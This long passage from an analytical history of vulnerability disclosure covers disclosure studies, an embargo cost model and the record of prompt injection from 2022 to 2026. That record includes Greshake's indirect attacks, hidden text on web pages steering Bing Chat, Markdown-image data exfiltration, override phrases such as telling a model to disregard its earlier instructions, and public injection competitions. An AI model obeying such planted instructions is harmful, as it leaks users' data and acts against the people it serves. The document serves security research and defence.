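Even if publishing a vulnerability speeds up the patch, it can leave defenders worse off if it brings many more attacks. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied both attackers and vendors. They found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that attacks also became more frequent, then declined over time.

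In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang used records from honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract and log attacks. They found that, on average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public but unpatched. Attacks fell at first when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then gradually declined when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had announced. This fits the warning by Christey and Wysopal that attackers learn from patches. If attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch itself, the vendor cannot prevent a wave of attacks by leaving the details out of its announcement.

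Honeypots record attacks by people who scan the internet for targets, and are likely to miss an attacker who wants one particular company's files. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras looked on real computers for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They used the antivirus company Symantec, where both had worked, as their source for a history of programs downloaded on 11 million Windows machines whose owners had agreed to share the data. The history covered about 300 million distinct files and went back to February 2008.

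The two researchers started with publicly disclosed flaws and looked up which malicious programs Symantec had linked to each one. They then searched the download history for the earliest copy of each program. If it had reached somebody's computer before the flaw was disclosed, they counted it as a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days.

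Levy and Schneier had argued from a few examples that attackers sometimes know of a flaw long before the vendor does. Bilge and Dumitras found the same in data from 11 million computers. But for 15 of the 18 zero-day flaws, attackers had reached fewer than 1,000 of those computers before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attackers also moved quickly on flaws that had not been zero-days. Of those eventually exploited, 42% had an exploit in the data within 30 days of disclosure.

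Attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, but that is a poor measure of harm, because a few secret attacks on well-chosen companies may do more damage than thousands of clumsy ones. Some of the increase may also be due to more attacks being detected. Symantec could link a program to a flaw only after somebody had identified the exploit, and disclosure often prompts antivirus companies to look. A program that an attacker used twice in secret and then discarded could easily escape the count. Bilge and Dumitras accept that criminals may have repackaged the same exploits to make new files, but doubt that this could explain so large a rise.

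The study also could not find flaws that attackers were using but nobody had ever disclosed, and it missed an average of eight known zero-day flaws a year, many of them connected with attacks through web pages or files that were not programs. The average of 312 days is probably too low, because some attacks may have begun before the records did. So attackers exploit secret flaws, sometimes for years, and many more attackers join in after publication. Whether an embargo is worthwhile depends partly on how often someone who would misuse a flaw finds it during the embargo.

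### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked in a paper whether finding security flaws was a good idea. He argued that if attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw themselves, finding it and announcing a patch might mainly alert them to it. He looked for evidence that finding flaws noticeably reduced the number left in a program, and found little. Andy Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He went through Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit the people who report each flaw, and found that just under 8% of the flaws had more than one independent finder. He treated this as evidence that rediscovery was not negligible.

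Two larger studies appeared in 2017. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the flaws had since become public. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, collected more than 4,300 flaws from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and looked for duplicate reports.

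| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Flaws in Microsoft's bulletins | The bulletin credits more than one independent finder | Just under 8% |
| RAND | About 200 exploits held by one private group | Somebody else finds the flaw and it becomes public | 5.7% within a year |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | More than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL | A second person reports the same flaw | 15% to 20% within a year |

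Herr and his coauthors estimated that people rediscovered 20% of Android flaws within 90 days. RAND's figure for the same period was below 1%. Much of the gap probably comes from who was looking and where. Many bounty hunters search browsers and phones, often running similar automated tools on the same new code, so two people can easily report the same flaw in the same month. A group that collects exploits for its own use prefers flaws that others will not find, because an exploit loses most of its value when the vendor issues a patch.

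The studies also differed in how likely they were to detect a second finder. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so their data left out rediscoveries by criminals or foreign intelligence services that kept quiet. A bug tracker records a duplicate even if the second finder never publishes, but most of the duplicates it records arrive soon after the original, because people have little reason to report a flaw after it is fixed. Microsoft's bulletins could miss a second finder who reported late or did not ask for credit.

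Judging an embargo requires knowing how often *attackers* find a flaw that a researcher has reported, which none of these figures measures. Bounty hunters' duplicates may overstate this rate if attackers search less thoroughly, while public disclosures may understate it because attackers hide what they find. Bilge and Dumitras mention that buyers of exploits sometimes pay in instalments, each due only if there is still no patch, which suggests that buyers don't expect a secret flaw to stay secret.

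### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula can combine the speed of repair with the risk of rediscovery. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real flaw. Suppose that users lose *L* per day once attackers know of a flaw, and that attackers discover a secret flaw at a constant rate of *r* per day. The chance that they know of it by day *t* is then 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up this chance over an embargo of *T* days gives the expected number of days on which attackers can exploit the flaw, so the expected cost of secrecy is

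*L* × [*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*]

If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers know of the flaw at once and can exploit it for the *P* days until a fix arrives. Users who read the announcement can avoid a share *m* of the loss, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. The cost of publication is

*L* × (1 − *m*) × *P*

Suppose *r* is 0.001, which gives attackers about a 31% chance of finding the flaw within a year. Suppose also that the vendor takes 15 days to fix a published flaw and that users avoid 30% of the loss. The loss from publication is then 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 *L*. The loss from keeping the flaw secret is about 3.9 *L* over 90 days and about 59 *L* over 365 days. The two losses are equal at an embargo of about 148 days. The loss from secrecy rises slowly at first because attackers probably do not know of the flaw yet, and then faster as it becomes more likely that they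 do.

The break-even point is sensitive to the rate of rediscovery. It is about one year at RAND's rate of 5.7% in a year, and about 96 days at the Android rate of 20% in 90 days. The second result is close to Project Zero's deadline only by coincidence, since *P* and *m* are made up, but the difference between the two results illustrates why a single deadline can suit one kind of product and not another.

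The vendor's speed matters even more. The example assumes that the vendor fixes the flaw within 15 days of publication, and that secrecy lasts for months. If the vendor would also fix it within 15 days of a private report, the expected harm from secrecy is only about 0.11 *L*, almost a hundred times less than from publication. Immediate publication is hard to justify when the vendor is that responsive. It is much easier to justify if the vendor would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed for a year, as many researchers experienced in the 1990s.

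The formula also assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw when the researcher reports it. If attackers already know, the loss from 90 days of secrecy is 90 *L* instead of 3.9 *L*. In this example, publication is as good as a 90-day embargo if there is about an 8% chance that attackers already know. This is a reason for Project Zero's much shorter limit when somebody is already exploiting a flaw.

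The formula also assumes the same daily loss whether one attacker has found the flaw or everyone has read about it. This favours publication, because Bilge and Dumitras recorded far more attacks after disclosure. If publication makes the daily loss ten times as large, the break-even point moves from 148 days to about 496.

The formula also treats a fix as the end of the danger, although many people install patches late or never, and the patch itself may alert attackers. It keeps *r* constant, although a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. It leaves out the benefit to other vendors, who may find the same mistake in their own products, and the effect of one publication on how quickly a vendor handles the next report. The share *m* is an average, but an announcement may save an expert nearly all of his loss and an unprepared user none, which is the unfairness Levy acknowledged.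 Finally, the formula assumes that a fix will arrive, and if none is possible, as may be the case with prompt injection in general, *P* has no natural end.

### Swire's model, and whether it carries over to AI

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, asked why software experts and soldiers hold opposite beliefs about secrecy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he separated how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, which gave him four cases.

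| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell those who can use it for defence, and try to keep it from attackers |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Military: keep it secret |

Software experts who say there is "no security through obscurity" are thinking of open-source software. They assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, while designers and other defenders learn a great deal. An army that hides its plans assumes the reverse. Swire thinks both can be right, depending on the circumstances.

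In Swire's account, a hidden defence such as a covered pit works well against the first attacker, but less well if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Attackers on the internet can usually do all of this easily. They can attack a mass-market program thousands of times on their own machines unnoticed, so its weaknesses rarely stay secret. Defenders can also change software more easily than they can rebuild a fortress. Swire therefore expects disclosure to help more often in computer security than in military matters, with exceptions such as passwords and some forms of surveillance. He identifies what to measure but does not measure it. Disclosing an unpatched flaw may greatly help both attackers and defenders, and people can still disagree about which it helps more.

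Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied the same kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). In 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. Researchers argued about whether this was wise, and some pointed to the tradition of openness in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the reasons for that tradition also apply to AI research.

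They argue that publication helps attackers less if the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if the knowledge leads to a good countermeasure that can spread to everyone who needs it. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders in this way, because a programmer can usually correct a flaw once he knows where it is, and the vendor can send the correction to millions of machines. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions instead. If a program can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, publishing the method may help researchers build detectors, but nobody can send a fix to everyone who might be deceived.

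Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers should not assume that the norms of software security will suit them, and should also look at other fields that handle dangerous knowledge. This falls short of a case for secrecy, since they accept that publication can help defenders of AI systems too. Their paper offers a framework with examples, but does not measure how often publication has helped or hurt. They were writing mainly about research that others could misuse, and prompt injection was not named until two years later, but their question about countermeasures applies to it too.

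## Prompt injection is found, named and shown on models that read the web, 2022 to 2023

Prompt injection was disclosed twice in 2022, first privately and then publicly. Preamble, a small American company that sells security for AI systems, reported it to OpenAI on 3 May. On 11 September the data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter, and Simon Willison named it the next day. Both disclosures concerned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that companies could rent and build into their own software.

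### Preamble's report to OpenAI

Jonathan Cefalu, a co-founder of Preamble, says he found the flaw and reported it on the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), his email concerned classification tasks, in which a model sorts text into categories, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. Its timeline ends there and lists no repair or agreed publication date. Under Project Zero's 90-day rule, the details would have come out on 1 August.

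Preamble first disclosed its finding publicly on 5 September, in the research paper *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which announced a major security vulnerability in GPT-3 and mentioned the report to OpenAI. The researchers added a line to the input that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and give a particular wrong category. In the GPT-3 example they printed, the model rated the wrong category as more likely than the right one by nearly 14%. They also tried 40 such injections on three smaller models. These worked 42.5% of the time on one model and 67.5% on the other two, but this is weak evidence that the models obeyed the instructions, because they only fill in a missing word from the words around it, and an injection changes those words. Much of the paper is about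 whether standard measures of text similarity detect the changed answers, so a developer building a chatbot had little reason to read it.

On 22 September, after the publicity over Goodside's examples, Preamble released its account of the private report. Cefalu announced the release in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) and claimed to have been the first to discover the attack. He wrote that he was making the report public because the issue was in the news and people had now used the attack in the wild.

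Preamble had a commercial interest in that claim. Its *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the report and then recommends the company's own product. The claim has some support from before the publicity, since the earlier paper mentions a report to OpenAI and appeared six days before Goodside's tweets. But the evidence for the dates in May and OpenAI's quick reply is correspondence that Preamble chose to show. GPT-3 had also been available since 2020, and other users may have noticed the same behaviour without reporting it.

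### Goodside's examples and Willison's name

Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore this request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. He then added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but the model printed the taunt again.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security problem, not just an amusing trick, because companies were already building products in the same way. He showed that an injection could also make the model reveal its developer's instructions, which a start-up might regard as its main trade secret.

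Willison recorded other people's attempts in the same post. Goodside proposed quoting the text to be translated in a format that programs use for data, but Brian Mastenbrook found an injection that still worked. Several people suggested having a second model check for injections. Marco Buono then wrote an injection that also told the checker to report that nothing was wrong, and the checker did. Anyone could now read that these obvious repairs had failed. If OpenAI had tried such repairs after Preamble's report, developers outside the company had learned nothing from the attempts.

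The public also began attacking a real product within days. A recruitment site, Remoteli.io, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. On 15 September users discovered that they could give it orders. They made it accuse a US senator of being a serial killer, threaten the president, and reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down.

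They could do so because copying an attack took no skill. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which tested variations on such attacks against 35 prompts from OpenAI's own page of examples, likewise concluded that simple handwritten inputs were enough. Schneier had worried in 2001 about programs that let unskilled people exploit a flaw, and here a sentence in English let them do it. The damage was small because the bot could only tweet. Willison told Ars Technica that an injection was unlikely to do harm if only the person who typed it saw the output.

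Writers have disagreed about whom to credit. Ars Technica's article originally said that Goodside had discovered the attack, as a copy on Slashdot shows, but a later version puts Preamble's paper first. Preamble's paper made the flaw public before Goodside did, although Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security company NCC Group, says that the flaw stayed under responsible disclosure until Goodside released it. Willison linked to Preamble's paper at the end of his post after a reader pointed it out, but people copied the tweets instead.

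### Why the remedy for SQL injection did not carry over

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection because GPT-3's customers joined their own instructions to whatever the user had typed, just as careless web developers had built database commands. An SQL injection usually depends on a quotation mark in the user's text, which the database takes as the end of that text, so it reads the rest as a command. Because SQL has a strict grammar, software can find and neutralise every such mark even without a parameterised query.

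At first Willison hoped that OpenAI could offer an equivalent of the parameterised query, so that he could send GPT-3 his instructions in one parameter and the untrusted text in another. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instructions and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. Presumably the model still processed both fields as one sequence of tokens. In April 2023 Willison added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing kinds of language model.

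Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes the programmer Glyph on why the problem is hard to solve. Defences against older injection attacks correct mistakes in syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax, so an injected sentence breaks no rule that a program could check. Developers can search the input for suspicious phrases, but a defence that stops 99% of attacks only delays an attacker who can keep trying, and nobody can test every sentence in every language. Willison added that a developer who did find a safe prompt would have to start again with each new version of the model, which might respond differently to the same words.

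A developer who read Rain Forest Puppy's early description of SQL injection could go through his own code and repair it. From Willison's post on prompt injection, developers could instead learn which products not to build, or at least which permissions not to give those products.

### Attackers who never talk to the model

In the attacks of 2022, the attacker typed to the model himself, and the main victim was the company that ran it. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues in Germany released a preprint about a different attacker, who has no access to the victim's conversation and needs to know almost nothing about the model. He can only put text where the victim's assistant will read it. He might plant the text on a website and push the site up the search results, hide it in a code library, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it into the chat.

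Greshake and colleagues expected the techniques to change, so they classified the attacks by the harm they do, borrowing from older lists of computer threats. They tried at least one attack of each kind.

| Kind of harm | What the injected text made the system do | System |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Coax the user into giving his real name, then put it in a link to the attacker's site | Mock assistant, Bing Chat |
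| Fraud | Promise a gift card and ask the user to "verify" his account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend harmful links | Bing Chat |
| | Forward the injected email to everyone in the address book | Mock assistant |
| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker's server, or save the injection in memory so that it returned in a later session | Mock assistant |
| | Change the code suggested to a programmer | GitHub Copilot |
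| Manipulated content | Give false summaries or slanted political answers, or suppress a newspaper as a source | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Run slow tasks before answering, or garble its own search queries | Bing Chat |

The mock assistants were programs that Greshake and colleagues had built on OpenAI's models before such products were on sale. They could search, open addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, but every tool returned prepared material and no request left the test environment. The experiments therefore show that a model will pass on an infected email when it has the tools to do so, which is how a worm spreads, but not that such a worm would have got through a real mail service with its own filters.

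The tests on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, used a working product. In one, the injected text was an instruction to find out the user's name without raising suspicion, with no advice on how to do it. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The model answered and asked whether he had plans. After he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. Later it offered him a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code made from his name.

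Greshake and colleagues also found that Microsoft's filters ended a Bing Chat session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but let the same kind of text through when it came from a web page. One attack worked even though the researchers had encoded its instructions so that they no longer looked like English.

Greshake and colleagues give examples rather than success rates, which they say are hard to measure in long conversations whose course depends on the user. They say that the injections often worked at the first attempt, and they left in their spelling mistakes to show how little care was necessary. The attack was weakest on GitHub Copilot, where it worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. They could not get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the products closest to their mock assistant.

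They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks and published all of them. They were unsure whether this was a new vulnerability in the usual sense, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. They also doubted that a clear-cut defence would appear soon, because researchers had spent a decade looking for one against related attacks on other kinds of machine learning. To limit the harm, they put no injections on public pages that other people's assistants might read.

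### Bing Chat and the open web page

The first version of the preprint relied on the mock assistants. Greshake told Vice that the team gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing the preprint, and then tried the same techniques there (*Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*). Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* linked to the resulting demonstration on 1 March 2023.

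The demonstration used Bing Chat in Microsoft's Edge browser, where, with the user's permission, it could run in a sidebar and read the page open beside it. The researchers made a page with instructions in letters of size zero, which a person cannot see. When a user had this page open and started a conversation on any topic, the assistant talked like a pirate and tried to find out the user's name. In other versions it asked for an email address, or said that it was placing an order for the user and needed a credit card number. The attack did not need the pirate accent, which was there only to make the change obvious.

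Greshake stresses that the user never had to mention the page. He told Vice that the instructions remained active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page, and that an attacker could plant them in a comment on someone else's site. The demonstration still required the user to type in the secrets. A careful person might have refused, but would have had to distrust Microsoft's assistant while using it in Microsoft's browser.

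Microsoft told Vice that it was aware of the report and was taking "appropriate action", and that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge. According to Greshake's page, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading anything on GitHub Pages, the free service that hosted the demonstration. The page does not date the block, but it was presumably a response to the report. The block disabled this copy of the demonstration, but an attacker could avoid it by using any other host. The May 2023 version of the paper still reports successful attacks on Bing Chat, using pages stored on the researchers' own computers.

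Greshake and colleagues avoided planting text in public, so they could not test whether Bing would pick up an injection through an ordinary search. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, tried something similar with his academic profile, according to a passage by Willison quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections*. Riedl added a line in white text on a white background asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing then described him that way when people asked about him.

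Riedl's test harmed nobody, and anyone could repeat it by asking Bing a question. It showed that text invisible to human readers could get from a public page into Bing's answers. It is less clear that Bing followed the hidden text as an instruction, because a search assistant repeats what it finds and might have called Riedl a time travel expert if the page had said so in ordinary text. Willison expected shops to try it next, with hidden requests to favour their products in comparisons.

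### Images that carry data away

An attacker could also steal data through a picture in the assistant's answer, without the victim clicking a link or typing in a secret. Chat assistants format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a short code displays a picture from a given web address. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how an attacker can use this. The attacker places text on a web page, perhaps in a comment or an advertisement, instructing the model to include a picture in its answer and add part of the conversation to the end of the picture's address. When the browser loads the picture, it sends that data to the attacker's server.

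The method works even on a chatbot with no email tool or access to files, because the conversation itself is private. It also gives the victim little to notice. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 14 April 2023) describes Roman Samoilenko's version for ChatGPT, which used a picture one pixel wide. Samoilenko changed the text users copied from a website, so that they pasted his instructions into the chat along with what they wanted.

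Rehberger had reported the image problem to OpenAI on 9 April. According to *ChatGPT Plugins* and SecurityWeek, OpenAI answered after some discussion that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Most attacks at the time required users to paste something into ChatGPT themselves, which made this answer easier to defend. But OpenAI was introducing plugins, which connected ChatGPT to websites and users' accounts. Rehberger had warned that plugins would let attackers exploit the flaw remotely. In May he demonstrated a related theft in which ChatGPT read a web page, fetched the user's latest email through a second plugin, and sent out a summary by opening a web address. He published a screenshot but withheld the injected text.

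Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* says that on 23 September he sent OpenAI a draft describing further techniques and received only an automated reply. In December he still managed to steal a consenting victim's conversation in a live demonstration. The next day he noticed that ChatGPT had changed.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new check. Before showing a picture, the ChatGPT website sent the picture's address to an OpenAI server, which checked whether it was safe. OpenAI did not explain how the server determined this. If the server rejected the address, the browser never contacted the attacker. The iPhone app did not yet have the check, because OpenAI had built it into the website and had to add it to each app separately. Rehberger made a separate address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits,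 and nine of them passed. By requesting one picture per character, he could still send out the word "hi", though this was slower and more likely to be noticed. In 2026, Ayush Paul also spelled out data through separate requests in an attack on Claude.

Willison called the solution "half-baked" and thought OpenAI should have blocked images from outside domains. Other companies used lists of permitted domains, which the browser enforces and outsiders can inspect. But Willison's collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* includes two such lists that failed in the same few weeks. Google's chatbot Bard loaded images only from Google's own domains, but anyone could run a small program on one of them to receive the data. Writer, a company that sold AI writing assistance to businesses, allowed a hosting service on which anyone could rent space.

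### What publication achieved

Rehberger and others reported the image flaw to several companies, whose replies are an early test of Schneier's claim that vendors act under pressure.

| Product | First response to the private report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI declined to change it | Partial fix in December 2023, eight months after the report |
| Google's Vertex AI | Google accepted the report after 22 minutes | Google confirmed a fix within 50 days |
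| Claude | Anthropic dealt with the flaw | Mitigated while ChatGPT was still open |
| Writer | The company denied that it was a security issue | Route closed within three days of Willison's post about it |

Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* gives the Google dates, and its *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* covers Claude. Microsoft also fixed the flaw in Bing Chat and, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, in a tool for developers. Private reports were therefore enough to get three large companies to fix the flaw. But the companies could expect Rehberger to write about it eventually, so the fixes are also consistent with the argument that the threat of publication is what makes companies act.

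Writer is the clearest case for publishing. On 29 November 2023, Greshake and the security company PromptArmor sent Writer an explanation and a video showing that hidden text on a web page could make its product leak documents a customer had uploaded. Writer replied on 5 December that customers' accounts had no access to websites. Willison publicised the case on 15 December, and by 18 December the route appeared to be closed. OpenAI acted far more slowly on ChatGPT, and publication may not have been what prompted it to act. The flaw was public from April, but OpenAI left it open through the summer and autumn while adding features that made it more dangerous.

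These cases also give some support to the premise that others may already know of a flaw. Goodside publicised the general weakness 131 days after Preamble had reported it, and Samoilenko's description of the image channel was public within five days of Rehberger's report. But all four were researchers or enthusiasts, and two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. These accounts don't identify any thief who used either method before it became public. That is only weak evidence that none did, because a one-pixel image leaves so little trace for the victim. People did observe abuse of the recruiters' bot, but it came after publication and copied the published attack.

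Users who had heard of the Bing demonstration could protect themselves a little by refusing to let the assistant read their open pages. Developers could do more. In May 2023 Phillip Carter described how his company, Honeycomb, had built a tool that turned customers' questions into database searches. Honeycomb designed it so that whatever the model produced could be undone and would never page an engineer at night, a defence that did not require knowing any particular attack. Awareness spread slowly, however. In December 2023, fifteen months after Willison's post, Meta published a guide to responsible AI development that mentioned prompt injection once and confused it with getting round content restrictions.

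The premise that somebody can make a fix held for the image channel, which ran through ordinary code, but not for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes. Preamble later conceded that GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix, which is why the flaw was still there when Goodside found it. In March 2023 OpenAI published a format that labelled which text came from the developer, the user and the model, and said that this was a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. By May its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less hopeful, saying that stopping them every time would take a new paradigm and that language models might never be suitable for some purposes.

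## Public testing, and the rules companies set for researchers, 2023 to 2026

Preamble, Goodside and Rehberger each found injections more or less alone and then had to decide whom to tell. From 2023, the organisers of several competitions instead invited anybody to attack a set of models, usually for prize money, and shared at least part of what worked. Entrants do not have to persuade a reluctant vendor that a finding is a flaw, because the organisers define success in advance. But the organisers still have to decide how much to publish, and some have published every prompt while others have published very few.

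### Competitions that published every prompt

The HackAPrompt competition ran in 2023 and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten tasks, which were modelled on real applications such as a translation bot. The injections were direct, with entrants' text going into a fixed place in the bot's prompt. Entrants solved a task if the model printed "I have been PWNED" or revealed a hidden key. They solved nine of the tasks within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

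People tried 560,161 prompts in the practice area, and 7.7% worked. The success rate was 83.2% for the 41,596 prompts they submitted for scoring, presumably because most people submitted prompts they had already seen succeed. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attempts the organisers counted.

Schulhoff and colleagues published all of the prompts without first giving the companies a period of private access. They had told their sponsors, including OpenAI and Preamble, that they would do this. They argued that anyone could already find jailbreaks online, that the prompts contained nothing harmful, and that the data would alert developers to the risk. The first argument is the same as Hobbs's argument about rogues and locks, but it does not fit the whole collection, because they also reported techniques in the same paper that they believed to be new.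 The second is true of the phrase the models had to print, but attackers could use the techniques for worse purposes, as the paper itself explains.

In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked several companies' chatbots in a similar public exercise. They mostly tried to get forbidden or false answers, which is jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

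Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition tested indirect injection. Sahar Abdelnabi, who had worked with Greshake, was one of its organisers. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant, which each entrant tried to control by sending it an email. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past any defences, and the assistant then sent a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email. Entrants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps had succeeded, but they could not see the model's answer.

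The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received about 371,000 emailed attempts. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of the emails, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of the missed emails made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000 of them, less than 1% of all attempts, also made it use the right address and message.

An attacker's chance of success is much higher than that because he can keep trying. At the hardest level, about one in six of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini with every defence switched on eventually got through. In a second phase, which had stronger defences and only the two simpler ways of retrieving emails, nobody beat all of the defences on GPT-4o-mini.

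Abdelnabi and colleagues released the platform, the attacks and their labels, but not a Microsoft detection program. They had warned entrants that the attacks would become public. They accept that attackers can use the collection too, and some of their later tests suggest how much it might help. The old attacks made GPT-4o misuse the email tool in 58% of cases and GPT-5 in about 23%, although nobody had written them for either model. The team then had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families and write 500 new attacks based on them. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

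A published collection of attacks can stay useful to attackers after companies have replaced the models it was written for. Defenders can use it too. In the competition's second phase, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of attacks from the first, so entrants had to devise different ones.

### Competitions that published a selection

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, runs the largest of these competitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored its March and April 2025 competition for agents, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that over 62,000 of 1.8 million attempted attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, and that all 22 models failed repeatedly.

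The paper calls all of these attempts prompt injections, but many were closer to jailbreaks. In one scenario, the entrant played a 14-year-old trying to get a shopping assistant to buy him a gun. Indirect attacks, for example through a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The comparison is rough because entrants chose which scenarios to attack and how. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% compared with 4.2%), which are what a thief would want someone else's agent to carry out.

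Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, or standard test, for later models. It planned to keep the leaderboard private "to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". A model is overfitted if its company trains it to resist the known attacks, so that it does well on the test but not against new attacks. The paper includes a few shortened examples and mentions releasing the benchmark, but Abdelnabi and colleagues later wrote that the dataset had not been released.

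In late 2025 Gray Swan began a recurring competition for indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from its first round. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent for his urgent emails, and text in a marketing email makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

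All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both, but may be able to reach thousands of agents with the same web page, so even a 0.5% success rate could make an attack worthwhile.

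| Competition | Entrants | Attempts | Success rate | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | 601,757 | 7.7% in practice, 83.2% of scored entries | All prompts |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–2025 | 839 | 461,640 | Under 1% in the first phase | All prompts, labels and code, except one Microsoft detector |
| Gray Swan's agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | About 3.4% | Results and shortened examples |
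| Gray Swan's indirect injection competition, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | Results, the test software and 95 attacks |

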